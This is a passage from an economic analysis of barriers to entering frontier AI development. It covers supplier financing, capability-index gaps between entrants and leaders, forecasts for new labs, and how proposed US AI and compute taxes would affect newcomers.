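Critics call the arrangements between Nvidia and its customers circular, because Nvidia helps to pay for its own sales. On this view, part of a startup's $2 billion round amounts to a discount on chips, so the size of the round overstates investors' confidence in the startup. The startup's survival may also depend on whether Nvidia keeps investing. Nvidia has invested in SSI, Thinking Machines, Reflection and Mistral, so several entrants could be affected at once if it stopped.

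Headline amounts can also be misleading. In August 2026, Nvidia announced a $105 billion guarantee for an OpenAI data centre in Ohio, and OpenAI promised to use only Nvidia equipment there. In November, Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief and interim chief executive, said the guarantee would apply only once financing, land, power and computing purchases were under way, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia spells out when its data-center loan guarantees apply* (2026), so a developer that can't arrange those things itself gets nothing from such a promise.

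Thinking Machines can train models just as well on chips funded by Nvidia as on chips funded by a pension fund. Epoch AI's study also shows that outsiders put their own money into supplier-backed deals. Junior lenders put $4.5 billion behind Anthropic's lease without any protection from Broadcom. Suppliers are arguably well placed to bear some of the risk, since they understand the equipment and may be able to place it with another customer.

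This reply works well for Anthropic, which has customers whose payments come from outside the circle, but less well for a startup with little revenue, whose supplier may be the only party willing to take the risk. Supplier financing does help startups enter, but it may not last, because it depends on suppliers' profits and strategy as well as on the startup's own merits. Kress said Nvidia would keep financing AI companies but was now looking hard at which ones to help.

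## How high are the barriers, judging by who entered and who stayed?

Nvidia and other investors have funded many attempts to build a frontier model, and the best way to judge those attempts is to compare the models. Epoch AI lists 23 models that set a record on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) between March 2023 and September 2026, with separate records for models with and without reasoning. OpenAI made 14 of them, Google five and Anthropic four. No entrant set a record, but several came within a few months of the best model, and some of those were close again a year later.

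### Turning points into months

Since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, the frontier's rise of about 14 points a year has made it easy to convert a gap in points to a gap in time:

months behind = points behind ÷ 14 × 12

Before September 2024 the best score rose by only 6 points a year, so 7 points, which now equal six months of progress, would have equaled 14 months.

Moonshot's Kimi K3, released on 16 July 2026, scores 157.3, compared with 162.5 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, the best public model at the time. The 5.2-point gap corresponds to a lag of 4.4 months.

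One can also compare dates. The blogger scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026), describes three ways to do this. For Kimi K3 they give similar answers:

- The next record above its score was GPT-5.4 Pro's, on 5 March, which puts Kimi K3 4.4 months behind. This method tends to understate the gap.
- The last record below its score was GPT-5.3 Codex's, on 5 February, which makes it 5.3 months. This method tends to overstate the gap.
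- Epoch AI's trend line reached 157.3 around 10 February, which makes it 5.1 months.

scaling01 prefers trend lines because they treat leader and follower alike, though they can hide a sudden change of pace.

The methods don't always agree so well. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had been, on average, four months and 8 points behind the best closed ones since January 2026. At 14 points a year, 8 points is about seven months. The two estimates differ because the frontier moves in jumps. A follower can match a four-month-old record just after the leader has moved far beyond it.

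The scores are also uncertain. Epoch AI's 90% interval for Kimi K3 runs from 154.7 to 159.7, or about two months either way.

### Where each entrant stood

The table uses ECI scores as of 1 September 2026. The last column of months counts from the day a public model first beat the entrant's score. An entrant counts as close to the frontier, the third stage of entry, if both methods put it within seven months, a generous reading of "about six".

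| Developer | Best model scored | ECI | Months behind, by points | Months behind, by date | Highest stage reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K3 | 157.3 | 4.4 | 5.9 | 4, with leeway |
| Alibaba* | Qwen 3.8 Max | 156.4 | 5.2 | 5.9 | 4 |
| xAI | Grok 4.6 | 156.2 | 5.4 | 6.8 | 4, with leeway |
| DeepSeek | V4 Pro (August version) | 155.2 | 6.3 | 6.8 | 4, with leeway |
| Meta* | Muse Spark 1.2 | 155.2 | 6.3 | 6.8 | 3 |
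| Z.ai | GLM-5.2 | 152.0 | 9.0 | 9.4 | 3, briefly |
| Thinking Machines | Inkling-Small | 150.2 | 10.6 | 10.8 | 2 |
| MiniMax | M3 | 147.8 | 12.6 | 12.8 | 2 |
| Nvidia* | Nemotron 3 Ultra | 143.1 | 16.6 | 17.0 | 2 |
| Mistral | Medium 3.5 | 142.5 | 17.1 | 20.5 | 3, in 2024 |
| Microsoft* | Phi-4 (2024) | 131.0 | – | – | 3, doubtful |
| Amazon* | Nova Pro (2024) | 123.9 | – | – | 2 |
| Xiaomi*, Reflection AI | None scored | – | – | – | 2 |
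| SSI, AMI Labs, Ineffable, Discovery Loop | None known | – | – | – | 1 |

\* Established company that entered late. Reflection released its first model in October 2026.

All 12 new companies in the table had funding. Eight (67%) have released a general-purpose model of their own, and five (42%) have been close to the frontier at some point. Three (25%) were still close about a year later, though none were close on the exact anniversary.

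Choosing 1 September makes the entrants look closer to the frontier than 7 July would have. On 7 July, the five developers at the top of the table were between 7.7 and 11.3 months behind by points, and none would have counted as close. All five then released better models within six weeks, while Claude Fable 5's score from June remained the best.

On 1 September the best model from Google, an incumbent, scored 157.1, just below Kimi K3. A five-month lag therefore doesn't distinguish an entrant from an established leader that is between major releases.

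Around the start of November, Artificial Analysis' *LLM Leaderboard* ranked Google first with 59, Anthropic second with 58 and OpenAI third with 57. The best entrants were Moonshot with 46 and Meta with 43, though a version of Meta's model with no listed price scored 50. xAI scored 35, Alibaba 34, and DeepSeek and Z.ai 32 each. Reflection's Beam scored 18, down from 30 before the index became harder.

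These scores can't be converted into months of lag, because Artificial Analysis has changed its tests too often. Thinking Machines' Inkling scored 41 in July, 25 in October and 12 in November, although the model itself didn't change. But the three incumbents scored within two points of one another, while most entrants were more than 20 points behind on the same tests, so the incumbents had probably widened their lead since the summer.

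### Who was still close a year later

The next table gives each developer's points-based gap when it first came close to the frontier and exactly one year later. The initial gaps for Mistral and Meta use the slower rate of 6 points a year that applied at the time.

| Developer | First close | Months behind then | Months behind a year later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | July 2024, Llama 3.1 405B | 2.1 | 12.4 |
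| Mistral | July 2024, Large 2 | 5.0 | 10.4 |
| Alibaba | September 2024, Qwen2.5-72B | 6.5 | 4.5 |
| xAI | December 2024, Grok 2 | 5.0 | 7.0 |
| Microsoft | December 2024, Phi-4 | 4.8 | 20.6 |
| DeepSeek | January 2025, R1 | 2.5 | 7.4 |
| Moonshot | July 2025, Kimi K2 | 5.9 | 9.8 |
| Z.ai | April 2026, GLM-5.1 | 6.6 | Not yet known |

Only Alibaba was clearly close on the anniversary, but testing on an exact date is harsh because developers release major models only every few months. Moonshot failed, but four days later it released Kimi K3, which cut its gap from 9.8 months to 4.4. If we allow three months on either side of the anniversary, xAI, DeepSeek and Moonshot all pass, while Meta, Mistral and Microsoft still fail.

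On the ECI, two companies from earlier sections were also further behind the frontier than their own statements implied. Mistral's claims for Medium 3 in May 2025 suggested that the company might have been close to the frontier, but on the index that model was between eight and ten months behind. Mistral had been closer with Large 2 a year earlier. In April 2026, DeepSeek judged its V4-Pro to be three to six months behind in reasoning. On the ECI it was 8.5 months behind by date and 10.7 by points, partly because OpenAI had released GPT-5.5 Pro the day before.

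September 2024 seems to have been a turning point. OpenAI's first reasoning models raised the best score by more than 6 points in one day, and the yearly rate of improvement then more than doubled. Meta and Mistral had kept up until then, but their next models fell behind. DeepSeek did well in the same period because it released a reasoning model within about four months.

xAI's distance from the frontier has varied from month to month. Grok 4 was its strongest release relative to the frontier. A year later, just after launching Grok 4.5, the company was 7.4 months behind. It narrowed the gap in August but appears to have lost ground again by November, when Musk's remarks to his staff became public.

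### Late entry by established firms

The six large technology companies in the table have had mixed results entering frontier AI development despite their wealth, which suggests that money is not the main barrier.

Alibaba has the best record of any entrant, new or established. Meta came within about two months of the frontier in July 2024, fell a year behind with Llama 4 and was not close again until it released Muse Spark in April 2026. Its absence from the frontier lasted about 16 months, and few startups could have paid for a recovery that long. Nvidia, which has better access to AI chips than anyone, was more than 16 months behind in September. It may not have been trying to win, because open models that run on its chips help sell them.

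Amazon's Nova Pro scored below the original GPT-4, which was 20 months older. Artificial Analysis lists several second-generation Nova models but gives them no score on its current index.

Microsoft counts as close only because of Phi-4, a small research model that scores slightly above Grok 2 on the ECI. That score may be too high. Epoch AI warns that the index overestimates some models because developers can optimise for particular benchmarks. Epoch AI's data include no later Microsoft model.

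Amazon and Microsoft had less reason than Meta to build their own leading models, because Microsoft had put close to $14 billion into OpenAI by late 2024 and Amazon was a large investor in Anthropic. Their weak showing is therefore poor evidence that they couldn't have entered, but it suggests that a lot of money isn't enough without a sustained effort.

Large technology companies also tried to buy expertise. In March 2024 Microsoft hired the founders and most of the staff of Inflection, a startup with a chatbot and its own large model, and paid the company $650 million to license its technology. Amazon made a similar deal with Adept, and Google with Character.AI. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) calls these deals "acquisitions-by-proxy" and notes that the Inflection deal drew attention from competition authorities as a possible takeover in disguise.

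All three startups are slightly too old to count as entrants here, and none appears to have come close to the frontier. Inflection's best model trailed GPT-4 by about ten percentage points on a standard knowledge test, eight months after GPT-4's release. Adding the three to the 12 new companies would lower the share that came close to the frontier from 42% to 33%.

Inflection had nevertheless ranked ahead of Anthropic on that test only weeks before Microsoft hired its team. The deal removed Inflection as a competitor before anyone could find out whether it would keep improving, and apparently didn't give Microsoft a frontier model.

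### How two economists changed their minds

Korinek and Vipra have described this market several times, so we can compare their expectations with what happened. They wrote a first draft in September 2023, when GPT-4 was well ahead of every other model and OpenAI had most of the market.

Their next version, *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2024), used data from February 2024. By then Google had caught up with OpenAI, scoring 90.0% to OpenAI's 90.1% on MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects. Mistral came third with 81.2%. Korinek and Vipra argued that the market was concentrated largely because of fixed costs. A developer has to spend heavily on computing, data and skilled staff before it sells anything, but serving each extra customer then costs little. One model can also serve many industries, so the company with the most customers can spread its costs furthest.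 They expected new models from Meta, Amazon and xAI but thought it unclear whether any of them could compete with the two leaders.

The November 2024 version of *Concentrating Intelligence* had a very different tone. It described "fierce competition" among the leading developers and counted 16 laboratories with models better than the original GPT-4. xAI was now third on LMSYS, a leaderboard where people compare two models' answers and choose the better one. Its Grok 2 model would win about 43% of comparisons with OpenAI's top model, according to the leaderboard's formula. Korinek and Vipra wrote that xAI's rise showed how contestable the market was "for someone willing to spend the requisite amounts".

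Korinek and Vipra gave two main reasons for the change. Many companies were willing to invest because they expected very large rewards, and each leader kept releasing better models to overtake the others. But the theory hardly changed, and the later version still identifies economies of scale and scope that may concentrate the market in future.

Both descriptions fit the record fairly well. According to Epoch AI, GPT-4 held the top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index for roughly a year, and no model since has led for much more than three months.

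By November 2024, however, the original GPT-4 was 20 months old, and beating it was a low bar. A model that only just did so would have scored about 10 points below OpenAI's o1-mini on the ECI. The LMSYS rankings probably made models look closer in ability than they were, because users often ask for things that don't need long reasoning.

The February 2024 ranking was also a poor guide to who would last. Anthropic came sixth, behind Mistral, Inflection and the Chinese startup 01.AI. On 1 September 2026, Anthropic had the best public model, and Mistral was at least 17 months behind. Most of Inflection's staff had gone to Microsoft, and Epoch AI had scored no new 01.AI model since March 2024.

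### Forecasts for the newest startups

In October 2026 FutureSearch, which sells automated research, forecast when six startups founded by well-known researchers would reach the frontier. It gives Reflection a 10% chance of getting there by June 2028, 25% by September 2029 and 50% by October 2031. Its median date for Ineffable is in 2036. It thinks Discovery Loop is highly unlikely to have a frontier model for many years, and that AMI Labs may never have one as an independent company.

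FutureSearch starts with what is known about each company, including its models, money, chips and aims. It then adjusts the dates for the general difficulty of matching better-funded incumbents, by a few months for SSI and several years for Discovery Loop. A takeover pushes the latest dates to "never" because it ends the company's independent attempt.

The forecasts are plausible, but FutureSearch explains its adjustments only in words and doesn't derive them from past cases. Earlier entrants were much faster, with Mistral coming close to the frontier 15 months after its founding and xAI after 21. Reflection launched in early 2024, so the median forecast has it taking more than seven years. This is partly because Mistral and xAI are known successes, whereas a forecast has to include the chance of failure. FutureSearch may also be forecasting something harder than coming within six months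 of the best model.

A rough calculation shows what catching up would take. If the frontier keeps rising by 14 points a year:

gap in a year = gap now + 14 − the company's own gain

Thinking Machines was 12.3 points behind on 1 September 2026. It would have to gain 19.3 points to be only 7 behind a year later. Mistral, which was 20 points behind before it released Large 4, would have to gain 27.

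For comparison, Meta gained 19.5 points between April 2025 and April 2026, when it replaced Llama 4 with Muse Spark. Moonshot gained 16.7 points between July 2025 and July 2026, and Mistral gained 7.2 points in a little under a year. Thinking Machines would therefore have to improve about as fast as Meta did, on a much smaller budget. That's possible, especially for a young company with easy improvements still to make, but FutureSearch has good reason to expect it to take longer.

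### Are the barriers low, high or in a different place?

Observers have drawn three quite different conclusions from this history.

**Barriers are low or falling.** Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (July 2026) said that "the frontier has opened up". Six developers had a model above 50 on its index, up from two in early June, and the six included xAI, Meta, Moonshot and Z.ai. Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) said that Kimi K3 had "all but erased" the American lead, citing the model's results in front-end coding tests.

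In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb calculates how long each leading open model took to match a closed one on the Artificial Analysis index. The lag was almost ten months for DeepSeek's V3 in December 2024 and has since fallen to two to three and a half months.

There is also little evidence that a shortage of general training data keeps newcomers out. Thinking Machines had no chatbot users to learn from, yet it collected more tokens for its first model than DeepSeek used for V4-Pro. A lack of private data, such as records of how professionals use a coding agent, may be a more serious obstacle.

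The case for low barriers is weaker on the ECI. DeepSeek V4 Pro was 2.2 months behind by yaroslavvb's measure, but its lag on the ECI, measured by date, was about four times as long. Epoch AI notes some evidence that developers of open-weight models optimise more aggressively for benchmarks. If so, even the ECI may understate how far they are behind the leaders. By November, most of the developers that Artificial Analysis had welcomed to the frontier in July were also far behind on its harder tests.

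Prices are better evidence that entry matters, and they are the test in Bain's definition of a barrier. In July, Kimi K3 cost $0.94 per task on the Artificial Analysis index, about half as much as Claude Opus 4.8, which scored one point lower. Grok 4.5 scored 54 at $0.31 per task. An entrant a few months behind can evidently limit what the leaders charge for their slightly older models. It has less effect on the price of the best model, and we can't tell how much profit the competition removed without knowing what these models cost to run.

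**Barriers are high and rising.** Korinek and Vipra argued this in an early version of their paper, based on fixed costs, and FutureSearch assumes something similar in its forecasts. Training costs have continued to grow.

But the number of entrants close to the frontier has also grown. Only xAI and Alibaba met the test on 1 September 2025, and five developers met it a year later. If rising costs had been shutting out existing entrants, the number would probably have fallen.

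The argument is stronger for companies that have yet to enter. Every new company that has come close to the frontier was founded in 2023 or earlier. The six startups founded by researchers are all younger, and none has come close. But only Thinking Machines and Reflection have tried in the usual way, and both released their first models in the second half of 2026, so it's too early to say that companies founded after 2023 can't reach the frontier. If neither has come close by the end of 2027, that conclusion will be much more plausible.

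One view is that companies can enter frontier AI development but cannot stay in it. Musk's warning to his staff fits this view, since xAI had one of the best models in 2025 and more computing power than almost anyone. The later version of Korinek and Vipra's paper is also compatible with it, because it describes fierce competition now and a tendency towards concentration later.

Seven developers first came close to the frontier more than a year before September 2026. Three of them, Meta, Mistral and Microsoft, were far behind a year later, which is a high rate of failure, and only Meta has returned. The other four have repeatedly fallen back and caught up again, so some entrants can stay. These four usually seem to be four to eleven months behind, depending on who released a model most recently. Epoch AI found a similar range for China as a whole, whose best models have trailed American ones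 by four to 14 months since 2023, with an average of seven.

This third view fits the record best if "staying" means never falling more than six months behind the leaders. Following six to nine months behind them looks feasible for a well-funded company with a strong team. Overtaking them has proved much harder. Grok 4 came first on one index in July 2025 but was still slightly behind OpenAI's o3-pro on the ECI.

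### Why the record may mislead

Companies that failed early may be missing from the record. A startup that ran out of money before releasing a model has no score, and neither does a project that a large company cancelled before release. Some others did release models and appear in Epoch AI's data. The Chinese startup Baichuan, for example, has several scored models from 2023 and none since. Adding Baichuan and 01.AI to the 12 new companies would lower the share that came close from 42% to 36%.

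An active developer may also lack an ECI score because it has too few benchmark results. Xiaomi, for example, has no score, although Artificial Analysis ranks its best model above Mistral's.

Every entrant also raised money during an investment boom. Investors valued companies such as Z.ai very highly relative to their sales, and may not do so again. The record therefore shows how many companies could enter when capital was unusually easy to get. With less money available, fewer would probably have tried, and companies like Meta would have had a bigger advantage because they can wait out a bad year.

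Mistral and DeepSeek have also had state support, and some customers prefer domestic suppliers. The two companies' survival is therefore weaker evidence of how a startup would fare in a country whose government is indifferent to its success.

Many entrants have also relied on other developers' published methods and models. If the leaders published less and restricted access to their best models, followers would have to do more of the research themselves, and the usual gap might grow from six months to a year or more. We can't tell from the record, because no entrant has approached the frontier without access to others' work.

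Finally, the sample is only 12 new companies. If they had been drawn at random, the 95% confidence interval would be 15% to 72% for the share that comes close to the frontier and 5% to 57% for the share still close about a year later. Even these wide ranges are too narrow, because the companies faced the same boom, bought chips from the same supplier and learned from the same papers. A change in any of those conditions could affect all of them at once.

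## How much would an added tax change entry?

In 2026, members of the US Congress introduced several bills to tax AI. None had become law by early December, and sponsors would have to reintroduce them in the new Congress in January 2027. One proposal would take half of a company's shares, but the other stated rates are low, about 2% or 3%. By comparison, the cost of training a leading model grows 3.5-fold a year. A low rate could still matter to a company that can barely raise enough money to start. The details of a tax may affect newcomers more than its rate does.

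### What lawmakers have proposed

Many proposals to tax AI are too vague to cost. Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026) reported in May that governments were struggling even to define what they would tax. By August, four American proposals had a rate attached, or at least a rough one:

| Proposal | Rate | What it taxes | Main exemptions |
|---|---|---|---|
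| AI Tax and Work Protection Act (Rep. Greg Casar) | 2% of the value of tokens or 3% of revenue, whichever is more | Large developers' AI services | Some research and nonprofit uses |
| Data-centre excise tax (Sen. Ron Wyden) | "Low single-digit" | Data-centre operators' gross receipts | Small local operators, and part of the tax on older sites |
| Data Center Community Reinvestment Act (Rep. Andrea Salinas) | 1 cent per kilowatt-hour | Data centres' electricity | Sites of 1 megawatt or less |
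| American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act (Sen. Bernie Sanders) | 50%, once | Shares in AI companies | Companies with AI receipts of $200 million or less |

The rates in Casar's bill apply while unemployment is 5% or lower and increase as unemployment rises (Osmonbekov, 2026, *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*). Two executives have also named rates they could accept. Dario Amodei of Anthropic suggested a 3% tax on revenue from using models, and Gabriel Weinberg, the founder of the search company DuckDuckGo, said his company would pay 10% on its use of AI tokens.

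Wyden's proposal comes closest to a compute tax, because it taxes what data centres charge for computing, but it gives no exact rate. The examples below therefore use 10%, 50% and 100% as well as the rates in the bills. Ten per cent is Weinberg's figure and the illustrative rate in *Token Taxes*, Paper Notes' summary of an academic proposal. The two higher rates are included to test whether the conclusions change under a much larger tax.

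Most of these taxes would raise money for displaced workers or for communities near data centres. Far fewer are meant to reduce the risks of AI. Sammet and Wale's *Data Taxation* proposed one such tax at a hackathon. It would apply to the training of any sufficiently large model, to slow progress towards artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can).

A tax on only final training runs would add little to the cost of entry. Those runs took about 10–23% of R&D computing at OpenAI and MiniMax, so a 10% tax on them would raise the R&D computing bill by 1–2.3%. Exempting runs below a certain size would also favour efficient followers, since DeepSeek's V3 took roughly 1/150 of the operations estimated for Grok 4.

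The theory of corrective taxes can also support a subsidy. Albrecht thinks it plausible that computing deserves one, because companies learn from each other's training runs. DeepSeek and Moonshot, for example, have exchanged methods, and newcomers gain the most from such exchanges. Whether a tax or a subsidy is right depends on how the risk to outsiders compares with the value of the shared knowledge, and both are very hard to measure.

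### How a tax rate converts into a delay

One way to judge a tax is to work out how long ordinary changes in cost take to have the same effect:

delay in years = ln(1 + tax rate) ÷ ln(yearly growth factor)

If costs grow 3.5-fold a year, they will be 3.5ᵀ times as high after T years. The formula gives the T at which that increase equals the tax. For a 10% tax, T is ln 1.1 ÷ ln 3.5 = 0.0953 ÷ 1.2528 = 0.076 years, or about four weeks.

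The table applies the formula to two growth rates from Epoch AI: the 3.5-fold rise in training costs and the 1.49-fold improvement in AI chip performance per dollar.

| Tax rate | Equivalent growth in training costs | Equivalent improvement in chips |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 9 days | 27 days |
| 10% | 4 weeks | 2.9 months |
| 25% | 2.1 months | 6.7 months |
| 50% | 3.9 months | 12.2 months |
| 100% | 6.6 months | 20.9 months |

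The first column of delays applies to a company trying to keep up with the leaders. With a 10% tax, it pays about as much as an untaxed company that starts four weeks later. The second column applies to a company with a fixed budget that needs a fixed amount of computing. The tax reduces how much computing it can buy, and it would have to wait almost three months for chips to improve enough to make up the loss. This wait is longer because chips improve more slowly than the leaders' spending grows.

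A company with a fixed budget may care more about reaching a given level of capability than about the amount of computing it can buy. With the threefold yearly gain from methods assumed earlier, better chips and methods together cut the cost of a given capability about 4.5-fold a year. A 10% tax would offset about three weeks of that decline, and a 100% tax about five and a half months.

A four-week lag is also about one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, less than the uncertainty in a typical model's score. A 100% tax would by itself put an entrant nearly eight points, or more than six months, behind. These estimates apply only if the entrant pays the tax and the leaders don't. If everyone pays and buys less computing, the gap need not grow at all.

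All these conversions treat the tax as a delay, but its effect may be worse. If investors decide that a project no longer makes sense, the company never starts. Even a company that waits for better chips is worse off, because without the tax the same chips would have given it 10% more computing. The formula also assumes that the buyer pays the whole tax, but sellers sometimes pay it instead.

### What a 10% tax would cost three developers

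The amount of tax owed depends heavily on what the tax covers. The table's figure for Anthropic is Epoch AI's annualised estimate for the third quarter of 2026.

| What is taxed | Amount | Tax at 10% | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3's final training run | $5.6 million | $0.56 million | Under six days' use of the cluster |
| xAI's capital spending in 2025 | $12.7 billion | $1.27 billion | A fifth of that year's operating loss |
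| Anthropic's computing, at the latest rate | Almost $40 billion a year | About $4 billion a year | About 6% of revenue |

The tax on V3's final run is trivial, but a newcomer would need to plan for a larger bill. A tax on all the research behind V3, which probably cost between $25 million and $58 million in computing, would have come to between $2.5 million and $5.8 million. A tax on the purchase of the cluster would have come to about $14 million. None of these sums would have stopped DeepSeek, which had a rich hedge fund behind it.

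xAI's bill is more serious because of its timing. A tax on buying chips comes due before the chips have earned anything, so xAI's investors would have had to find another $1.27 billion in a year when the business was already losing $6.4 billion. They could probably have done so, given that SpaceX and xAI together raised almost $35 billion that year from shares and loans.

Anthropic would pay the most, but it has revenue to pay with. Even so, a 10% tax would have added about $1 billion to its costs in the third quarter of 2026, nearly tripling its $567 million operating loss.

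### Have entrants already absorbed larger increases?

Entrants have coped with cost increases far larger than any of these taxes would cause. The cost of training a leading model more than triples every year, while even a 100% tax would only double it. Yet the number of entrants close to the frontier rose from two to five in the year to September 2026. It might therefore seem that a 10% tax would have little effect on entry.

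The comparison has a serious flaw: companies got better models for their higher training bills, but they would get nothing for paying a tax. Suppose Quillon, the imaginary startup, spends $1 billion on computing and earns $1.2 billion from the resulting model, which leaves $200 million. If a model that costs three times as much also earns three times as much, Quillon is left with $600 million. A 25% tax on the original computing adds $250 million in costs but no revenue, so the $200 million surplus becomes a $50 million loss. Quillon could try to raise its prices, since its rivals pay the tax too, but only so far before customers who can run a similar open-weight model themselves would switch to it.

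Rising rents are a better comparison because, as with a tax, customers pay more for the same chip. The price of a one-year H100 contract rose 38% in the five months to March 2026, and Nebius raised several of its rates by about a fifth in October. Within a year, these increases had the effect of a tax much larger than 10%.

New companies kept entering despite the rent increases. Thinking Machines and Reflection released their first models after the first increase, and Discovery Loop raised $1.2 billion. This is decent evidence that a 10% tax would not have stopped most of them. It isn't conclusive, because some developers had signed contracts before rents rose, and investors may have tolerated high rents that they expected to fall, whereas they would presumably expect a tax to last.

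### The company that was barely funded

The entrants on record are also poor evidence of how a tax would affect entry. DeepSeek and Discovery Loop, for example, had more investors than they needed and would not have struggled with a 10% tax. A tax stops teams that would otherwise have only just persuaded their investors, and nobody keeps a list of those teams.

A guess about how hard money is to raise gives a rough idea of how many there might be. Suppose that each time the sum needed to enter doubles, half as many teams can raise it. The number of entrants is then proportional to 1 ÷ (1 + tax rate), if the tax applies to all their costs:

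- A 10% tax keeps out 9% of them.
- A 50% tax keeps out a third.
- A 100% tax keeps out half.

A compute tax doesn't apply to salaries, which made up 29–49% of development costs for the four models that Cottier and colleagues studied. A 10% compute tax therefore raises total costs by only 5–7% and keeps out a similar share of teams. In a group the size of the 12 new companies examined in the previous section, it would keep out less than one company on average.

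The guess about fundraising could be wrong in either direction. During a boom, investors may have more money than good teams to give it to, so needing a slightly larger budget would exclude almost nobody. In a slump, investors might reject most projects if their costs rose by even a few per cent.

A tax can also weaken a company after it has entered. Reflection's funding would cover its deals with Nebius and SpaceX for about two years if it spent the money on nothing else. A 10% tax on both deals would shorten that to 21 months. A 100% tax would shorten it to less than nine months, hardly enough time to train and improve another generation of models before asking investors for more money.

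A 10% compute tax would probably have a small but real effect on entry. The low single-digit rates in the bills would have an effect too small to notice among the other changes in this market. Entrants might not survive a tax of 50% or 100%, even though they survived rising training costs.

The calculations suggesting that a 10% tax would not harm entrants also suggest that it would delay the leaders by only a few weeks. That is a drawback if the purpose of the tax is to slow AI down.

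### Why the type of tax matters to newcomers

Most newcomers lose money for years and owe no tax on profits during that time, but they would owe a tax on computing from the first day. The table compares five taxes on Quillon, which spends $1 billion on computing in a year and has no revenue, and on Anthropic at its rate in the third quarter of 2026. It assumes that sellers pass on their taxes in full.

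| Tax | Quillon | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of computing | $100 million | $4 billion |
| 3% of revenue | Nothing | $2 billion |
| 1 cent per kilowatt-hour | $8.5 million | $340 million |
| 21% of profit | Nothing | Nothing, given its operating loss |
| 50% of shares, once | Nothing yet | Shares equal to half of its equity |

In Epoch AI's cost model, the electricity tax would add less than 1% to the total yearly cost of a one-gigawatt data centre. The data centre uses about 7.2 billion kilowatt-hours a year, so it would owe $72 million, which would add 12% to its electricity bill.

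A tax on revenue burdens newcomers much less than a tax on computing. A 6% revenue tax would take about as much from Anthropic as a 10% compute tax, and nothing from Quillon. The 3% revenue tax Amodei suggested would therefore cost Anthropic far more than its future rivals, at least until those rivals had customers.

A revenue tax can still be hard on a company with high sales and a thin profit margin. Michel (2026), of the libertarian Cato Institute, objects that Wyden's tax could exceed 100% of such a company's profit. Suppose a small cloud company rents out $1 billion of computing and makes a $20 million profit. A 3% tax on its receipts would be $30 million, or 150% of its profit, and it would have to raise its prices or close. If it raised its prices, startups that rent from it would indirectly pay part of the tax.

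Casar's bill may also tax some companies that have no customers, depending on how it defines its tax base. *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026) describes a tax on the tokens companies sell, while *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, PRIA's automated summary of the bill, describes a tax on the tokens they process. Developers generate huge numbers of tokens for their own use in reinforcement learning. If the tax counted those, a startup could owe money before its first sale, unless the exclusion for research applied.

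### A tax that costs nothing at the start

Under the bill text from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, a new company would owe nothing until its AI receipts passed $200 million. It would then hand over shares equal to half of its outstanding equity. Leddy's *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity* reports that the bill's deadline for separating AI from other businesses runs from the day a company first meets the definition, so companies that meet it later would apparently owe the tax too.

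Investors would take the tax into account when deciding whether to invest. Suppose a venture fund puts $1 billion into each of ten startups. Nine fail, and the fund's stake in the tenth becomes worth $15 billion, so it gains $5 billion overall. If the tax takes half of that stake, the fund gets back $7.5 billion and loses $2.5 billion, so it would have been better off backing none of them.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's early investors would lose just as large a share of their stakes, but they have already put in their money, so the tax would discourage only newcomers. Of the four proposals, this one seems the most likely to reduce entry, even though the tax would first be due so late.

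### Exemptions and old equipment

*Proposal for the Taxation of Data Centers* (2026), the Senate Finance Committee Democratic staff's white paper setting out Wyden's tax, says the tax would fall mainly on new data centres. For all but the largest companies, the tax would fall by the share of a site's equipment that was put into service before 2024. An operator that put $1 million of equipment into service in 2023 and $4 million in 2025 would get a 20% reduction, while a newcomer with only new equipment would get none.

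This is a barrier even under Stigler's narrow definition, because the newcomer bears a cost that an established competitor partly avoids. It would do little to protect Google or Microsoft, since the largest companies don't get the reduction. It would mainly favour older, mid-sized cloud companies over new ones, and the advantage would fade as the older companies replaced their chips.

A tax on receipts could also miss companies that use their own computers. If Google trains a model in its own data centre, nobody pays Google for the computing, while a startup that rents the same chips creates taxable receipts for their owner. To prevent this, the staff propose calculating a minimum for the largest operators, based on the cost of their equipment, their running costs and a profit margin. They suggest $25 billion of data-centre assets as an example of a starting threshold. A separate rule would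 cover data centres that mainly serve a customer spending at least $2 billion a year.

Companies below those limits would apparently owe nothing on computing they did for themselves. Entrants with their own clusters, as High-Flyer and DeepSeek had in 2023, would therefore do better than entrants that rent. Most startups avoid a large sunk cost by renting, so the tax would favour newcomers with wealthy parent companies.

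Ending 100% bonus depreciation for new data centres, which the white paper also proposes, might help startups relative to incumbents. The rule lets a company deduct the full cost of equipment from its taxable profit in the first year. At the 21% federal rate, a profitable company that buys $1 billion of chips saves $210 million in tax that year. Without the rule, it would get the deductions later. A startup with no profit can't use the deduction when it buys its chips, so it would lose less, although its landlord might charge it more.

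### Would foreign developers escape?

Critics of these proposals have tended to focus on jobs and foreign competition rather than startups. Think tanks quoted in Leddy's *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals* warned that taxing American data centres could drive construction overseas. Palmer Luckey, founder of the weapons company Anduril, said a token tax would make "foreign models and products more attractive" (quoted in The AI Daily Brief).

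Of the five entrants that were close to the frontier in September 2026, three are Chinese (Moonshot, Alibaba and DeepSeek) and two are American (xAI and Meta). An American tax on computing would raise costs for the American companies and largely miss the Chinese ones. It might change which countries entrants come from without much changing how many there are.

Luckey's objection depends on where the government collects the tax. A tax on American data centres would miss a model running in Singapore, but a tax on sales to American customers could cover it, which is why *Token Taxes* favours collecting at the point of consumption. The Senate staff would tax services that data centres in space sell to American customers, but left the treatment of data centres in other countries for further study.

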